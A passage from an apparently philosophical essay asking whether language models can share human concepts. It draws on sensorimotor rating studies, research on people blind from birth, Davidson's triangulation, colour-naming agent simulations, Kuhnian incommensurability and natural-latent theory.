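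For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 words. Xu and colleagues used seven of the scales: how good or bad a thing is, how exciting, how much in control it makes people feel, how big it is, how masculine or feminine, how concrete, and how easy to imagine. They call these scales non-sensorimotor because none is about a particular sense or part of the body, although excitement, for instance, involves the body.

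For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body, such as the hands and arms or the torso. The two sets share 4,442 words.

The researchers gave the same tasks to four language models, which are now old. They classed GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 as trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 as trained on text and images. When the researchers asked the models how much they experienced something by smelling it, the models replied that they had no body. So the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it that way, which means all the models' ratings are predictions about people.

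On most of the non-sensorimotor scales, the models' ratings correlated above 0.5 with people's average ratings. For GPT-4, the correlation was 0.93 for how good or bad a thing is, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hands and arms. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

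| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This comparison favours the models because one person's ratings are noisy, whereas a model can predict something close to the average, which agrees with most individuals better than they agree with each other. GPT-4 did agree with individuals better than they agreed with one another on sight, touch, and actions with the hands and arms. The decline from left to right is still convincing. The researchers had 22,730 pairs of people to compare for each non-sensorimotor scale, but only 105 for each sensory scale and 196 for each motor scale. Having fewer pairs makes it harder to detect that a model falls short, yet they detected this more often on the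 sensory and motor scales.

Ratings on separate scales don't show how words relate to one another. "Pasta" and "roses" may both get high ratings for smell, but pasta is more like noodles than like roses because of how it looks and tastes. Xu and colleagues therefore treated each word's ratings as coordinates and compared the distances between words, much as Laakso and Cottrell did with colours.

For the two OpenAI models, the match with people was only about 0.01 to 0.03 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but about 0.2 lower on the motor scales. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both. All four models do badly on movement, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is because people write less about it or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body. Adjusting for how concrete the words are hardly changed the pattern, so concreteness doesn't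 explain the gap.

Xu and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect of training on images. The more closely a scale was related to sight in the human ratings, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This relation explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 scales, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. The gains extended to related scales, such as touch and how easy a thing is to imagine, and the researchers think knowledge from images may have spread to these scales.

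But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than training on images, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues also mention that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, did about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, so images are apparently not necessary for that level of agreement.

The study measures part of a conception. A model that underestimates how much people experience flowers by smell has a false belief about flowers, or about people, but this doesn't show that its word "flower" is about something other than flowers. Even perfect ratings wouldn't show that it knew what a flower smells like, since a person who had never been able to smell could learn from conversation that other people enjoy the scent of roses.

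### Colours and animals without sight

We can ask how much of a human conception depends on one sense by studying people blind from birth. The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow could repeat the fact while believing that "yellow" refers to the flowers' texture.

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults who were blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants read the names of animals in Braille or print, ranked some by size and height, and sorted 30 into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers also measured how easily sighted people could put each property into words. A property scored higher when people used fewer words to describe their piles and agreed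 more on which words to use.

| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily sighted people put it into words | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Correlation between the two groups' sorting | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average correlation of a sighted person with the sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average correlation of a blind person with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, even though colour is the easiest part of appearance to describe. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed most about colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they can infer that a pigeon has feathers because it is a bird. But an animal's kind is a poor guide to its colour, since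 animals as different as swans, sheep and polar bears can all be white.

The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted ones knew hippos have bare skin. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Most sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because ostriches and giraffes both have long necks and legs.

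Inference is sometimes more accurate than looking. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish. Most of the sighted participants said that sharks have skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

Another possible explanation comes from Locke and is close to Harnad's view. Blind people know shapes by touch, so "round" means as much to them as to anyone, but they may be able to connect "white" only with other words. Kim and colleagues can't fully rule this out, but they doubt it because other studies show that blind people know a good deal about colour, for example that red and orange are alike and that both differ from blue.

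The group's next study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), supports them. Blind and sighted people answered questions about the colours of familiar and invented objects. As Kim explains in posts on the blog New Savanna (2021), blind adults often disagreed about the usual colour of things like strawberries and stop signs. But they made the same predictions as sighted people about the invented objects, based on whether the object was natural or made by people and whether its colour mattered to its function. For example, blind people, like sighted people, expect two bananas to be the same colour, and for the same reasons (National Eye Institute, 2021).

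These participants understood how colour works but often didn't know isolated facts about it, which is almost the reverse of what Locke expected. He thought a blind person could learn such facts without understanding colour. Barratt, a staff writer for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, says the participants' understanding almost certainly comes from language. Kim is more cautious and says language is part of the answer.

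Blind people may also know such a fact but make little use of it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but did not use colour to sort them into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who became blind early in life judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly.

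Sighted and blind people may store the same relations in different parts of the brain. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an imaging study which found that the visual cortex encoded the similarity of colours in sighted people, while language-related regions encoded it in blind people. This is a human example of concepts that share a structure but not a physical code. However, *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports no especially large difference between the groups anywhere in the cortex for words such as "sparkle".

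### From blind people to text-only systems

The participants who believed that hippos have fur were clearly still thinking about hippos. They were just wrong about them, as John was about mushrooms. So a person can lack a whole sense without this changing what their concepts are about, even for concepts of colours, which can be perceived only by sight. This is evidence against the view that a person must perceive something through the relevant sense to have a concept of it.

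A blind person who has stroked a dog and held an egg knows what fur and roundness are, and can use that knowledge to understand descriptions of animals they have never touched. In Harnad's terms, they have more than enough grounded words to make sense of the others. Each sense may be dispensable because the rest make up for it, but a text-only system has no senses to rely on. Blind people's understanding of such descriptions therefore isn't evidence that a system could do without perception altogether.

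Helen Keller, whom Butlin mentions, was deaf and blind from infancy, yet she learned English, earned a degree and wrote books. Her case is closer to a text-only system's, but she still had touch, taste, smell and a body she could move.

Blind people also live among sighted people, can ask them questions, and have their own reasons to care about the answers. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of a blind person who wants to match the colour of a shirt to a pair of trousers. If blind people understand colour better than a language model does, their social lives may explain this as much as their other senses do, and these studies can't separate the two explanations.

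Language models also have an advantage in this comparison, because their training data probably includes thousands of sentences about white polar bears and grey elephants, while the blind participants had often not learned the colours of particular animals. A model could therefore give more correct facts about colour than a blind person and still have a poorer conception of animals in general, because it has never handled an animal.

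For movement, where Xu and colleagues found the largest gap, Butlin gives the example of the athlete Zion Clark, who was born without legs but can surely understand a report that someone kicked a penalty. His case counts against the view that a concept of kicking includes the ability to kick. Some theorists see a sign of this in the fact that reading the word "kick" activates parts of the brain that control the legs. But Clark can move the rest of his body, so his case has the same limitation as the studies of blind people.

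### Mary and the colour red

Sensations are a harder case, because a sensation seems to be nothing more than what it feels like. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned everything science can teach about colour, but has never seen any. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Most people think she learns something new, namely what it is like to see red.

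Jackson concluded that physical science leaves out some facts about experience. Many philosophers reply that Mary learns no new fact and only acquires a new concept for something she already knew about. This would be a phenomenal concept, one that only someone who has had the experience can possess. If such concepts exist and chatbots have no experiences, then humans have some concepts that no chatbot can share.

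Derek Ball argued in 2009 that phenomenal concepts don't exist. Before Mary leaves the room, she can read and write about red and accept correction from people who have seen it. If social externalism is right, she already has the concept that the English word "red" expresses, just as Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis. So experience isn't necessary for that concept. The same argument works for every sensation that has a name.

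A defender of phenomenal concepts can reply that "red" expresses two concepts. Mary has the ordinary one in her room and gets the phenomenal one when she leaves. But suppose that Mary, still in her room, and Joan, who has seen red all her life, both think that seeing red is a conscious experience. Mary's thought can contain only the ordinary concept. That leaves three ways to describe Joan:

- Her thought contains the phenomenal concept, so she and Mary are thinking different things although they would use the same sentence.
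- She has two concepts for which she would use the word "red".
- She doesn't have the phenomenal concept either.

Butlin finds all three unattractive. The third is certainly hard to accept, since Joan has had the experience. But a common variation on the story shows that the second is more plausible than he allows. Suppose Mary leaves her room and sees a red wall, but nobody tells her what the colour is called. She can think about that colour, remember it later, and wonder whether it was red. She therefore has two concepts of one colour, by the same test that separates the concept of Cicero from the concept of Tully.

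Once someone tells her that the wall was red, she has no reason to keep two separate concepts. She could use a single concept of red and add the remembered colour to her conception of it. Whether seeing red gave her a new concept or only a richer conception then depends on how one counts concepts. In either case, she could already understand the sentence "Rashes are typically red" while she was still in her room, and it was about the same colour for her as for everyone else.

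### A chatbot's headache

If a chatbot feels nothing, it is like Mary, but its case is more extreme. She has never seen red but has seen black, white and grey, while the chatbot has never felt a headache or anything else. Butlin points out that people usually fall short in the opposite way. Burge's patient knew how arthritis feels but was wrong about the medical facts, whereas a chatbot might be right about the causes, effects and treatment of headaches without having felt any pain. So someone could accept that the patient can think about arthritis but doubt that the chatbot can think about headaches.

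Butlin applies both sides of the argument about Mary to this case. If Ball is right, the chatbot can acquire the concept that the word "headache" expresses by using the word as people do. If "headache" expresses two concepts, the chatbot can have only the ordinary one, but that should be enough for it to understand a user who says "I have a headache". It can take the sentence to be about a pain in the user's head, ask whether the pain began suddenly, and recommend seeing a doctor if it did. The problem also doesn't arise for concepts such as arthritis and rash. Nobody needs a phenomenal concept of pain to think about an inflamed joint, even if only someone who has felt pain can have that concept.

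On Shea's account, a conception of a headache includes sensory images and feelings, and the chatbot's conception lacks these. Joan, who has had migraines, can remember one and realise that a visitor with a migraine would like the curtains closed. The chatbot has to get this from what people have said about migraines. It may have access to more of what they have said than Joan does, but it has no memory of pain to draw on when they haven't covered something.

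If externalism is right, the chatbot can still refer to headaches, and to any colour, smell or movement that has a name. But people can perceive far more than they have names for. Joan can think about the exact smell of her cellar after rain, but there is no word for it from which a text-only system could learn her concept. If she described it as "the smell of my cellar after rain", the system could use her description to refer to the smell, but couldn't recognise it elsewhere. Without a description, the system would have no way to think about that smell in particular.

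## Does sharing a concept require interaction with others?

Joan could name the smell of her cellar by standing there with John and saying "that's the cellar smell". John could then use the name too. A machine with a chemical sensor might learn it the same way. In both cases, Joan and the learner respond to the same smell and to each other. Davidson called this interaction triangulation, and he believed that nobody could think without it.

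### Triangulation

In *The Emergence of Thought* (1997), Davidson points out that simple triangulation doesn't require thought. Certain monkeys make one sound when they see a snake, another for an eagle and a third for a lion. The other monkeys climb, run or hide accordingly, perhaps without seeing the threat themselves. They have learned to connect each other's reactions with things in their surroundings. Davidson doesn't think these monkeys have beliefs, so triangulation can't be enough for thought, but he gives two reasons for thinking it is necessary.

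One reason concerns what a thought is about. Davidson holds that, in the simplest cases, a thought is about whatever causes it. But when Joan sees a cow, the causes of her thought include the cow, the light that reaches her from it, and the pattern this light makes on her retina. Davidson says her thought is about the cow and not the pattern because John responds to the cow too. Different light reaches John's retina, but the two chains of causes meet at the cow.

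The other reason is that believing something requires knowing that one could be wrong. Suppose Joan has learned to expect a cow whenever John says "cow". One day he says it when there is only a horse. Her expectation fails, which makes it possible to think that one of them has made a mistake. Davidson's claim is that without other people there would be no such thing as getting it right or wrong, not that the majority is always right. He adds that the partners need language, because only language lets them use their situation to form judgements about the world.

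### A machine behind a screen

Davidson had already applied this view to machines in *Turing's Test* (1990). The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Davidson left out the person and asked what the messages could show about the machine.

He grants that knowledge of English and of the world must have produced the machine's fluent, well-informed answers, but that knowledge may be a programmer's. The programmer may have understood how words relate to things and given the machine only the relations among words. The interrogator can't rule this out, because she never sees which things prompt the machine to use its words.

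Davidson thinks the Turing test shows the interrogator too little of the machine's outward behaviour. In his view, she also needs to watch it respond to dogs and chairs that they can both see.

Even that isn't enough, because someone may have built the machine to say "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes near. Davidson imagines a person who has met only "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't dogs. When this person first sees a dog and calls it a "dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. Davidson sees no reason to think that the word means anything when it comes from a computer that has never encountered either animal. He accepts that an artefact could think, whatever it is made of, but he thinks it would need the right history and would have to resemble a person physically in important ways.

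The claim that the interrogator can't find out from typed messages what a machine means is different from the claim that a machine without the right history means nothing. The first supports the second only if thoughts must be open to interpretation by someone else, as Davidson believed. Without that assumption, a text-only system might have thoughts about dogs that a typed conversation can't confirm. Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, also rejects the inference that Turing's machine has no concepts because it lacks the right causal connections, although he accepts that such connections are part of some concepts.

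Davidson also says, in his remarks about history, that you don't know a person you have never "seen or talked to or corresponded with", which implies that letters can be enough to know someone. If letters can connect someone to a person, perhaps training data can connect a model to dogs. Davidson would probably reply that a letter writer already has many words tied to experience. That reply resembles Harnad's argument about grounded words, and it relies on perception more than on interaction.

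### Does a second creature help?

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, doubts that the presence of a second creature singles out the cause that a thought is about. If two people watching the news cry out at the same moment, the picture on the screen causes both cries, but so do the television signal, the studio broadcast and the event being reported. Similarly, whatever produced the cow is a cause of both Joan's and John's responses to it. John's presence rules out Joan's retina as the cause her thought is about, but it doesn't rule out the earlier causes they share.

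We naturally take Joan and John to be responding to the cow because cows strike us as alike. Ludwig agrees that we interpret each other this way, but he argues that Davidson can't rely on it. Davidson wanted to show that outward facts about behaviour and surroundings fix what people think, and what strikes us as alike is a fact about our own minds. Interpreting another creature this way also assumes that it finds the same things alike. That assumption is reasonable between people, but Ludwig points out that a creature that could sense magnetic fields might sort its surroundings quite differently.

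We can partly check this assumption in neural networks by measuring neighbour overlap, the extent to which two networks treat the same items as similar. Image networks and language models agreed mainly on broad categories, so a person and a machine may be able to triangulate on a cow without being able to triangulate on its breed.

Ludwig also argues that one thinker can discover an error without a partner. In his example, someone sees what he takes to be a man on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, he sees a small withered tree in the same place. Men don't turn into trees, so he must give up one of his beliefs. His earlier and later views of the hillside play the role that two people's views play in Davidson's account.

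The most common objection is that triangulation presupposes the thoughts it is meant to explain. If Joan and John merely react to each other, as the monkeys do, their reactions have too many common causes to determine what they are thinking about. If Joan takes John to be responding to the cow, she is already thinking about a cow. The philosopher Claudine Verheggen, who defends Davidson, accepts part of this objection. According to Sultanescu (2020), in *Book Symposium*, Verheggen argues that some circularity is unavoidable because nobody can explain meaning in terms that don't already involve it. Her account describes what thought requires without explaining it in simpler terms. Ludwig answers that if the facts about one individual can't determine what she thinks, adding another individual won't help.

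I think Ludwig is right that Davidson hasn't shown that thought depends on interaction. But his objections are much weaker against a more modest claim about partners like Joan and John, who already have thoughts and find similar things similar. Looking at the same object and comparing responses narrows down what each of them means. On Verheggen's version, two partners are enough, and what they mean need not match a wider community's usage, whereas for Burge it would have to. A machine that talked only to Joan could then come to share concepts with her.

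### Agents that name colours

In 2005, Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme published simulations that tested what interaction adds. The agents had to divide a continuous range of colours, and nobody had decided beforehand which division was correct. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) describes the simulations as an approach to Harnad's symbol grounding problem.

In one condition, agents in populations of ten learned without communicating. In each round, an agent received four colour samples, chosen at random from 1,269, and had to find a category that fitted one of them and none of the others. If it failed, it added a category or adjusted an old one. After 1,000 rounds, the agents succeeded nearly every time, but they had divided the colours differently. On a measure where 0 means identical categories, the average distance between agents was 9.2 to 9.8 within a population and 10.1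 to 11.3 between populations, so agents from the same population were hardly more alike than agents from different ones.

In another condition, the agents also played a guessing game in pairs:

1. Both agents see the same samples. The speaker chooses one and finds a category that sets it apart.
2. The speaker says its word for that category, or makes one up.
3. The hearer points to the sample that best fits the category it connects with the word.
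4. If the hearer doesn't know the word or points to the wrong sample, the speaker shows it the right one, and the hearer adjusts its words and categories.

*Cultural Evolution of Categorization* (2018) reports that agents who learned with language came to agree strongly, though not completely, with others in their population, while agents who learned alone did not.

The lone learners ended up with different categories even though they had the same senses, learning method and world. This is limited evidence against the idea that separately formed systems converge because they model one reality. Steels and Belpaeme deliberately used samples without statistical structure, so nothing about the colours favoured one division over another. Lone learners might agree much more about animals, which come in kinds. The simulations suggest that interaction matters most where several ways of dividing the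 world are equally good.

Guessing games may also give learners more help than children get. Vogt and Smith (2005), in *Learning colour words is slow*, object that children are slow to match colour words to the right colours, while the simulated agents learn fast. They prefer models of cross-situational learning, in which a learner infers a word's meaning from what is common to the situations where people use it. Such a learner has to hear people talk about things in view, but nobody has to correct it.

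A simpler model, the Category Game, shows in more detail how using words can lead agents to share categories. In *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns* (2009), each agent starts with one unnamed category that covers the whole spectrum, and splits a category whenever it needs to tell apart two colours within it. At first, agents use many different words for similar categories. When a game succeeds, both players keep only the word that worked for that category, so competing words disappear. The remaining words then spread to neighbouring categories and join them into larger ones, which nearly the whole population shares. Two agents can therefore agree on what to call a colour even if the smaller categories within these larger ones differ.

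### Short names

People also make up names with a partner. Suppose Joan and John have the same photographs of strange mushrooms, and she describes one at a time so that he can find it. Psychologists call this a reference game. She might start with "the one like an umbrella that somebody left out in the rain". John asks whether she means the grey one, and she says yes. The next time she describes that photograph, she says "the wet umbrella", and soon "umbrella" is enough. The short name works because of what the two have said to each other. A stranger who heard only "umbrella" might pick another photograph.

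*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to explain why so little information can be enough. The complexity *K*(*c*) of a concept *c* is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of *c*. If the program can also use the listener's experience *e*, the length is *K*(*c* | *e*), which may be far smaller. Someone who has never seen an avocado can learn which fruits are avocados from a few examples, because their experience supplies the rest. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, but they show that how much information partners need to share a name depends on what they already have in common.

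People can use the same name for something but have different conceptions of it, as Marti and colleagues' study of animals and politicians showed. Sharing a word may even keep them from noticing such differences, because each person assumes the other means the same thing by it.

Words may have brought the simulated agents' categories together because an agent that pointed to the wrong sample found out at once and had to adjust. People seldom find out that they disagree about whether seals are graceful, because nothing they do with the word "seal" depends on it. If so, shared labels should make people's conceptions more alike mainly where a difference would lead them to pick the wrong thing.

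### Correcting a machine

When a user corrects a language model during a conversation, the correction becomes part of the model's input. If Joan tells a chatbot that "umbrella" means the grey mushroom, its later answers can follow this convention. But the model's weights don't change, so the convention is lost when the conversation ends unless the system stores a record of it.

Training on human feedback does change the model's weights, and with them its conceptual network. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it the main way a text-only model's states come to be about the world. But the feedback comes from people hired to compare answers, not from Joan, and the change affects every user. John, by contrast, can adopt Joan's name for a mushroom mid-sentence and still remember it next week.

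In Davidson's terms, each way supplies part of a triangle. When someone checks a text-only model's answer about mushrooms and gives it a low rating, that person responds to the model and, through a book or a walk in the woods, to mushrooms, but the model receives only the rating. When Joan and a chatbot that accepts images discuss a photograph, both respond to the photograph and to each other, but the exchange usually has no lasting effect on the chatbot.

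Feedback may also contribute less to a model's concepts than its earlier training on text. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, left feedback out of their discussion because evidence at the time suggested that models learn most of their capabilities earlier, by predicting text. They were replying to critics who argue that a child couldn't learn a language just by listening to the radio. Children have senses, can move things about, and get feedback from the adults who look after them. Van Dijk and colleagues accept these differences but point out that models still learn a lot from text. So even if children acquire language through interaction, other systems may be able to acquire it in other ways.

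It is hard to tell whether a model has taken up a convention or a correction. If a newcomer joins the conversation, the model should stop saying "umbrella" and go back to a longer description. It should ask a question when a description fits two photographs but not when it fits only one. After Joan explains that puffballs are mushrooms, it should also change its count of the mushrooms in a basket that contains puffballs. If it only apologises and repeats her sentence, it hasn't accepted the correction. It should sometimes resist correction, because a model that accepts every false correction is no better at identifying mushrooms than one that ignores all corrections.

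Some doubt remains however many such tests a model passes. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, treat a concept as something that appears in infinitely many observations. By their definition, a learner understands the concept if, after some finite number of observations *T*, it settles on a correct encoding and keeps it from then on. An observer generally can't know that the learner has reached *T*. Pictures labelled "kitchen", for example, might equally illustrate "indoors" or "furniture", and a picture that distinguishes them may not have come up yet. Achille and Soatto conclude that a network can convey its understanding to others only through continued interaction and checking.

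Unlike Davidson, Achille and Soatto hold that a network may have understood a concept long before anyone else can be sure of it, so interaction provides evidence of understanding but doesn't create it. The same uncertainty exists between people, because Joan hasn't checked what John would say about every mushroom.

### Norms or referents?

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, the philosopher Reto Gubelmann (2024) argues that grounding is the wrong thing to look for. In his view, Harnad's symbol grounding problem came out of the computational theory of mind, which treats thinking as operations on inner symbols, and it arises for ordinary language only if one assumes a questionable theory of meaning. He thinks that pragmatic norms, the rules for using words properly in a shared practice, are enough. For example, someone who calls a mushroom edible should be ready to say that it is safe to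 eat, and should take the claim back on learning that it made somebody ill.

Harnad replies in *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, his published exchange with ChatGPT. He repeats that at least a minimal set of a system's words must be tied directly to things the system can detect and interact with. He distinguishes how well a tool works from whether it understands. He also suspects that meaning requires feeling, but says he can't explain why.

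Part of this dispute is about which norms count. A text-only system can follow or break norms that connect sentences with other sentences. But it never has the chance to follow norms that connect words with things, such as the norm against calling a stone in front of you a mushroom. If Gubelmann's norms include these, he and Harnad disagree less than they seem to.

But sharing a concept doesn't require being able to follow every norm of this kind, since people blind from birth can share the concept of red. Gubelmann's view also has the advantage of explaining why correction matters, since a rule that nobody ever enforced would hardly be a rule. A chatbot that withdraws a claim when a user shows it to be false takes some part in the practice, though it may lack other things the practice requires.

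### Having concepts, acquiring them and repairing them

The claim that having concepts at all requires interaction has weak support. Davidson's argument requires more of a second creature than it can provide, and Ludwig's man on the hillside can find his own mistakes. The colour agents that learned alone were already good at telling colours apart. Davidson wouldn't count their categories as concepts, even if the agents had also played guessing games with each other.

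Interaction matters more for acquiring shared concepts, though a learner need not take part in it. An extra agent that only watched the others play would hear the words and see where the players point, so it could learn the population's categories without playing. A text-only system is in a similar position, except that it can't see the pointing. Its training data contains an enormous number of conversations in which people explain, misunderstand and correct each other. So even if a community needs interaction to settle on a concept, a learner can acquire it from a record of that interaction. This weakens the argument from isolation, according to which a system's lack of interaction is a reason to think it has no contact with things.

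Interaction is hardest to replace when two systems already have concepts that almost match. If Joan counts truffles as mushrooms and John doesn't, they could talk about mushrooms for years without noticing the difference. Comparing their networks might reveal it, but they can't look inside each other's heads. But if John says there are no mushrooms in a basket of truffles, Joan can ask what he means, and they can agree on how to use the word. She can do the same with a chatbot, as long as it keeps to what they agreed.

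## Can one system learn a concept that only the other has?

Joan and the chatbot could settle their difference over truffles because each already had a concept of mushrooms that nearly matched the other's. Sometimes one side has no concept that comes close. If John has never heard of morels, he doesn't yet share Joan's concept of them, but he will soon learn it if she shows him a few in the woods. Someone who has never felt pain may be unable to share a phenomenal concept of pain at all, if there are such concepts. A machine might have some concepts that people could learn if taught, and others that no person could ever learn. It is easier to show that a concept can be learned than that it can't, because one successful lesson is enough, whereas a lesson may fail only because it was taught badly.

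### Phlogiston and oxygen

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that the theories before and after a scientific revolution can be incommensurable, so that neither theory's terms translate fully into the other's. The eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually well. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he took it to be air without its phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier called the same gas oxygen and held that burning things take it up.

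"Phlogiston" can be translated as "lack of oxygen" in only some sentences. Where Priestley would say that the air around a dying candle is full of phlogiston, Lavoisier would say that it is short of oxygen. But phlogiston was also supposed to be an ingredient of every metal, which explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A lack of oxygen can't explain that, and modern chemistry has no single word that can replace "phlogiston" in all its uses. Kuhn later stressed that such failures are usually local. Priestley and Lavoisier meant the same by most of their words, and only a small group of interdependent terms had no direct translation.

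Davidson, who thought that nobody could think without triangulation, also denied that two thinkers could have entirely different sets of concepts. His argument in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) runs roughly as follows:

1. Two thinkers have entirely different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate any of one's language into the other's.
2. To count as a scheme at all, the foreign one must fit the evidence, and sentences that fit all the evidence there could be are simply true.
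3. We understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true only by translating it. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.
4. So the idea of a scheme that is largely true but wholly untranslatable makes no sense.

Step 3 is the easiest to doubt, because it makes what others can think depend on what we can understand. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined people who never develop beyond the mental level of a nine-year-old. If they reasoned like Davidson, they would conclude that if they can't grasp a concept, nobody has it. They would be wrong, because other people understand relativity theory.

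Davidson also doubted that partial failures of translation reveal different concepts. In his example, a friend watches a ketch sail past and says "Look at that handsome yawl". The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands, so the friend may have seen the mast in the wrong place, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. To interpret him, we have to assume that most of what he believes is true, and even then we can often explain his words by either a difference in belief or a difference in meaning.

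This is a good reason not to count every odd use of a word as a foreign concept. But a few words in a language may have no translation even when nearly all the others do, as Kuhn's examples of local failure illustrate. People can also learn concepts without translation, as children do when they learn their first language. Kuhn pointed out that a historian can likewise learn to use "phlogiston" by reading the old chemists, and then teach it to students together with related terms. English speakers might therefore be able to learn a machine's concept even if it has no equivalent in English.

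### When translation is guaranteed

Two people who expect exactly the same observations may explain them with different hidden variables, which neither observes. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a hidden variable in one thinker's model must be expressible in terms of those in another's.

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Call the two batches *X*₁ and *X*₂. Joan and John give the same probability to every possible series of tosses, but each of them uses a hidden variable of their own, Λ, to explain what the batches have in common. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions that such a variable can meet:

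- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, one batch gives no further information about the other, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either batch alone is enough to work out Λ, so *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0. Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. If Joan's variable is a natural latent and John's meets the first condition, then his determines hers. Joan's variable can be learned from either batch alone, so it is something the batches have in common. John's variable captures everything the batches have in common, so it must contain hers.

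No weaker condition on Joan's variable would guarantee this. John could use the complete record of the first batch as his hidden variable, since someone who knows that record can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. He could also use the complete record of the second batch. So for Joan's variable to follow from every variable John might choose, it must follow from each of these records.

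Real cases seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions. In their example, the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Suppose John thinks in terms of the exact bias, while Joan thinks only about which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch almost always has the same majority, so someone who sees only that batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Joan's variable. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most twice as much uncertainty, about 0.12 bits, so John can express Joan's concept in his own terms. Joan can't express his, because she can't tell from a majority of heads whether the coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time.

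If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell give the bias of a die as an approximate example, since the first 500 rolls and the second 500 yield about the same estimate. The example can only be approximate because no batch determines the bias exactly. Rounding the coin's bias to the nearest tenth makes it easier to work out from one batch, but the rounded bias no longer explains everything that the batches share. If the first batch of 1,000 flips has 660 heads, the second will probably have closer to 660 than 740, although both numbers round to a bias of 0.7.

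Temperature is a better example of a natural latent. Any sizeable portion of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same temperature, and once we know it, learning the detailed state of one portion gives us practically no information about the state of a distant one. Physicists also kept the concept of temperature when they gave up the theory that heat was a fluid called caloric, and we would hope that a natural latent would survive such a change of theory.

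However, people and machines may not meet the theorem's assumptions. Both sides must make the same predictions about the two observations, but a machine with a concept that we lack will often predict better than we do. The theorem then doesn't apply to the observations for which that concept matters. The two sides must also divide the world into the same parts, which a machine with unfamiliar sensors might not do. John's variable must account for everything the parts have in common, whereas a neural network may rely on many incomplete patterns. Some pairs of observations have no interesting natural latent. Finally, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two sides would still have to work out which words stand for which variables.

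### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should make up words for machine concepts, as they do for other things they often need to refer to but have no word for. They assume that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently, and they expect careful inspection to reveal differences even where a concept seems to be shared. One example is a unit in an early language model that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity varied with how positive a text was. Hewitt and his co-authors would call this sentiment with a subscript M, for "machine", to remind people that it probably differs from what they mean by sentiment.

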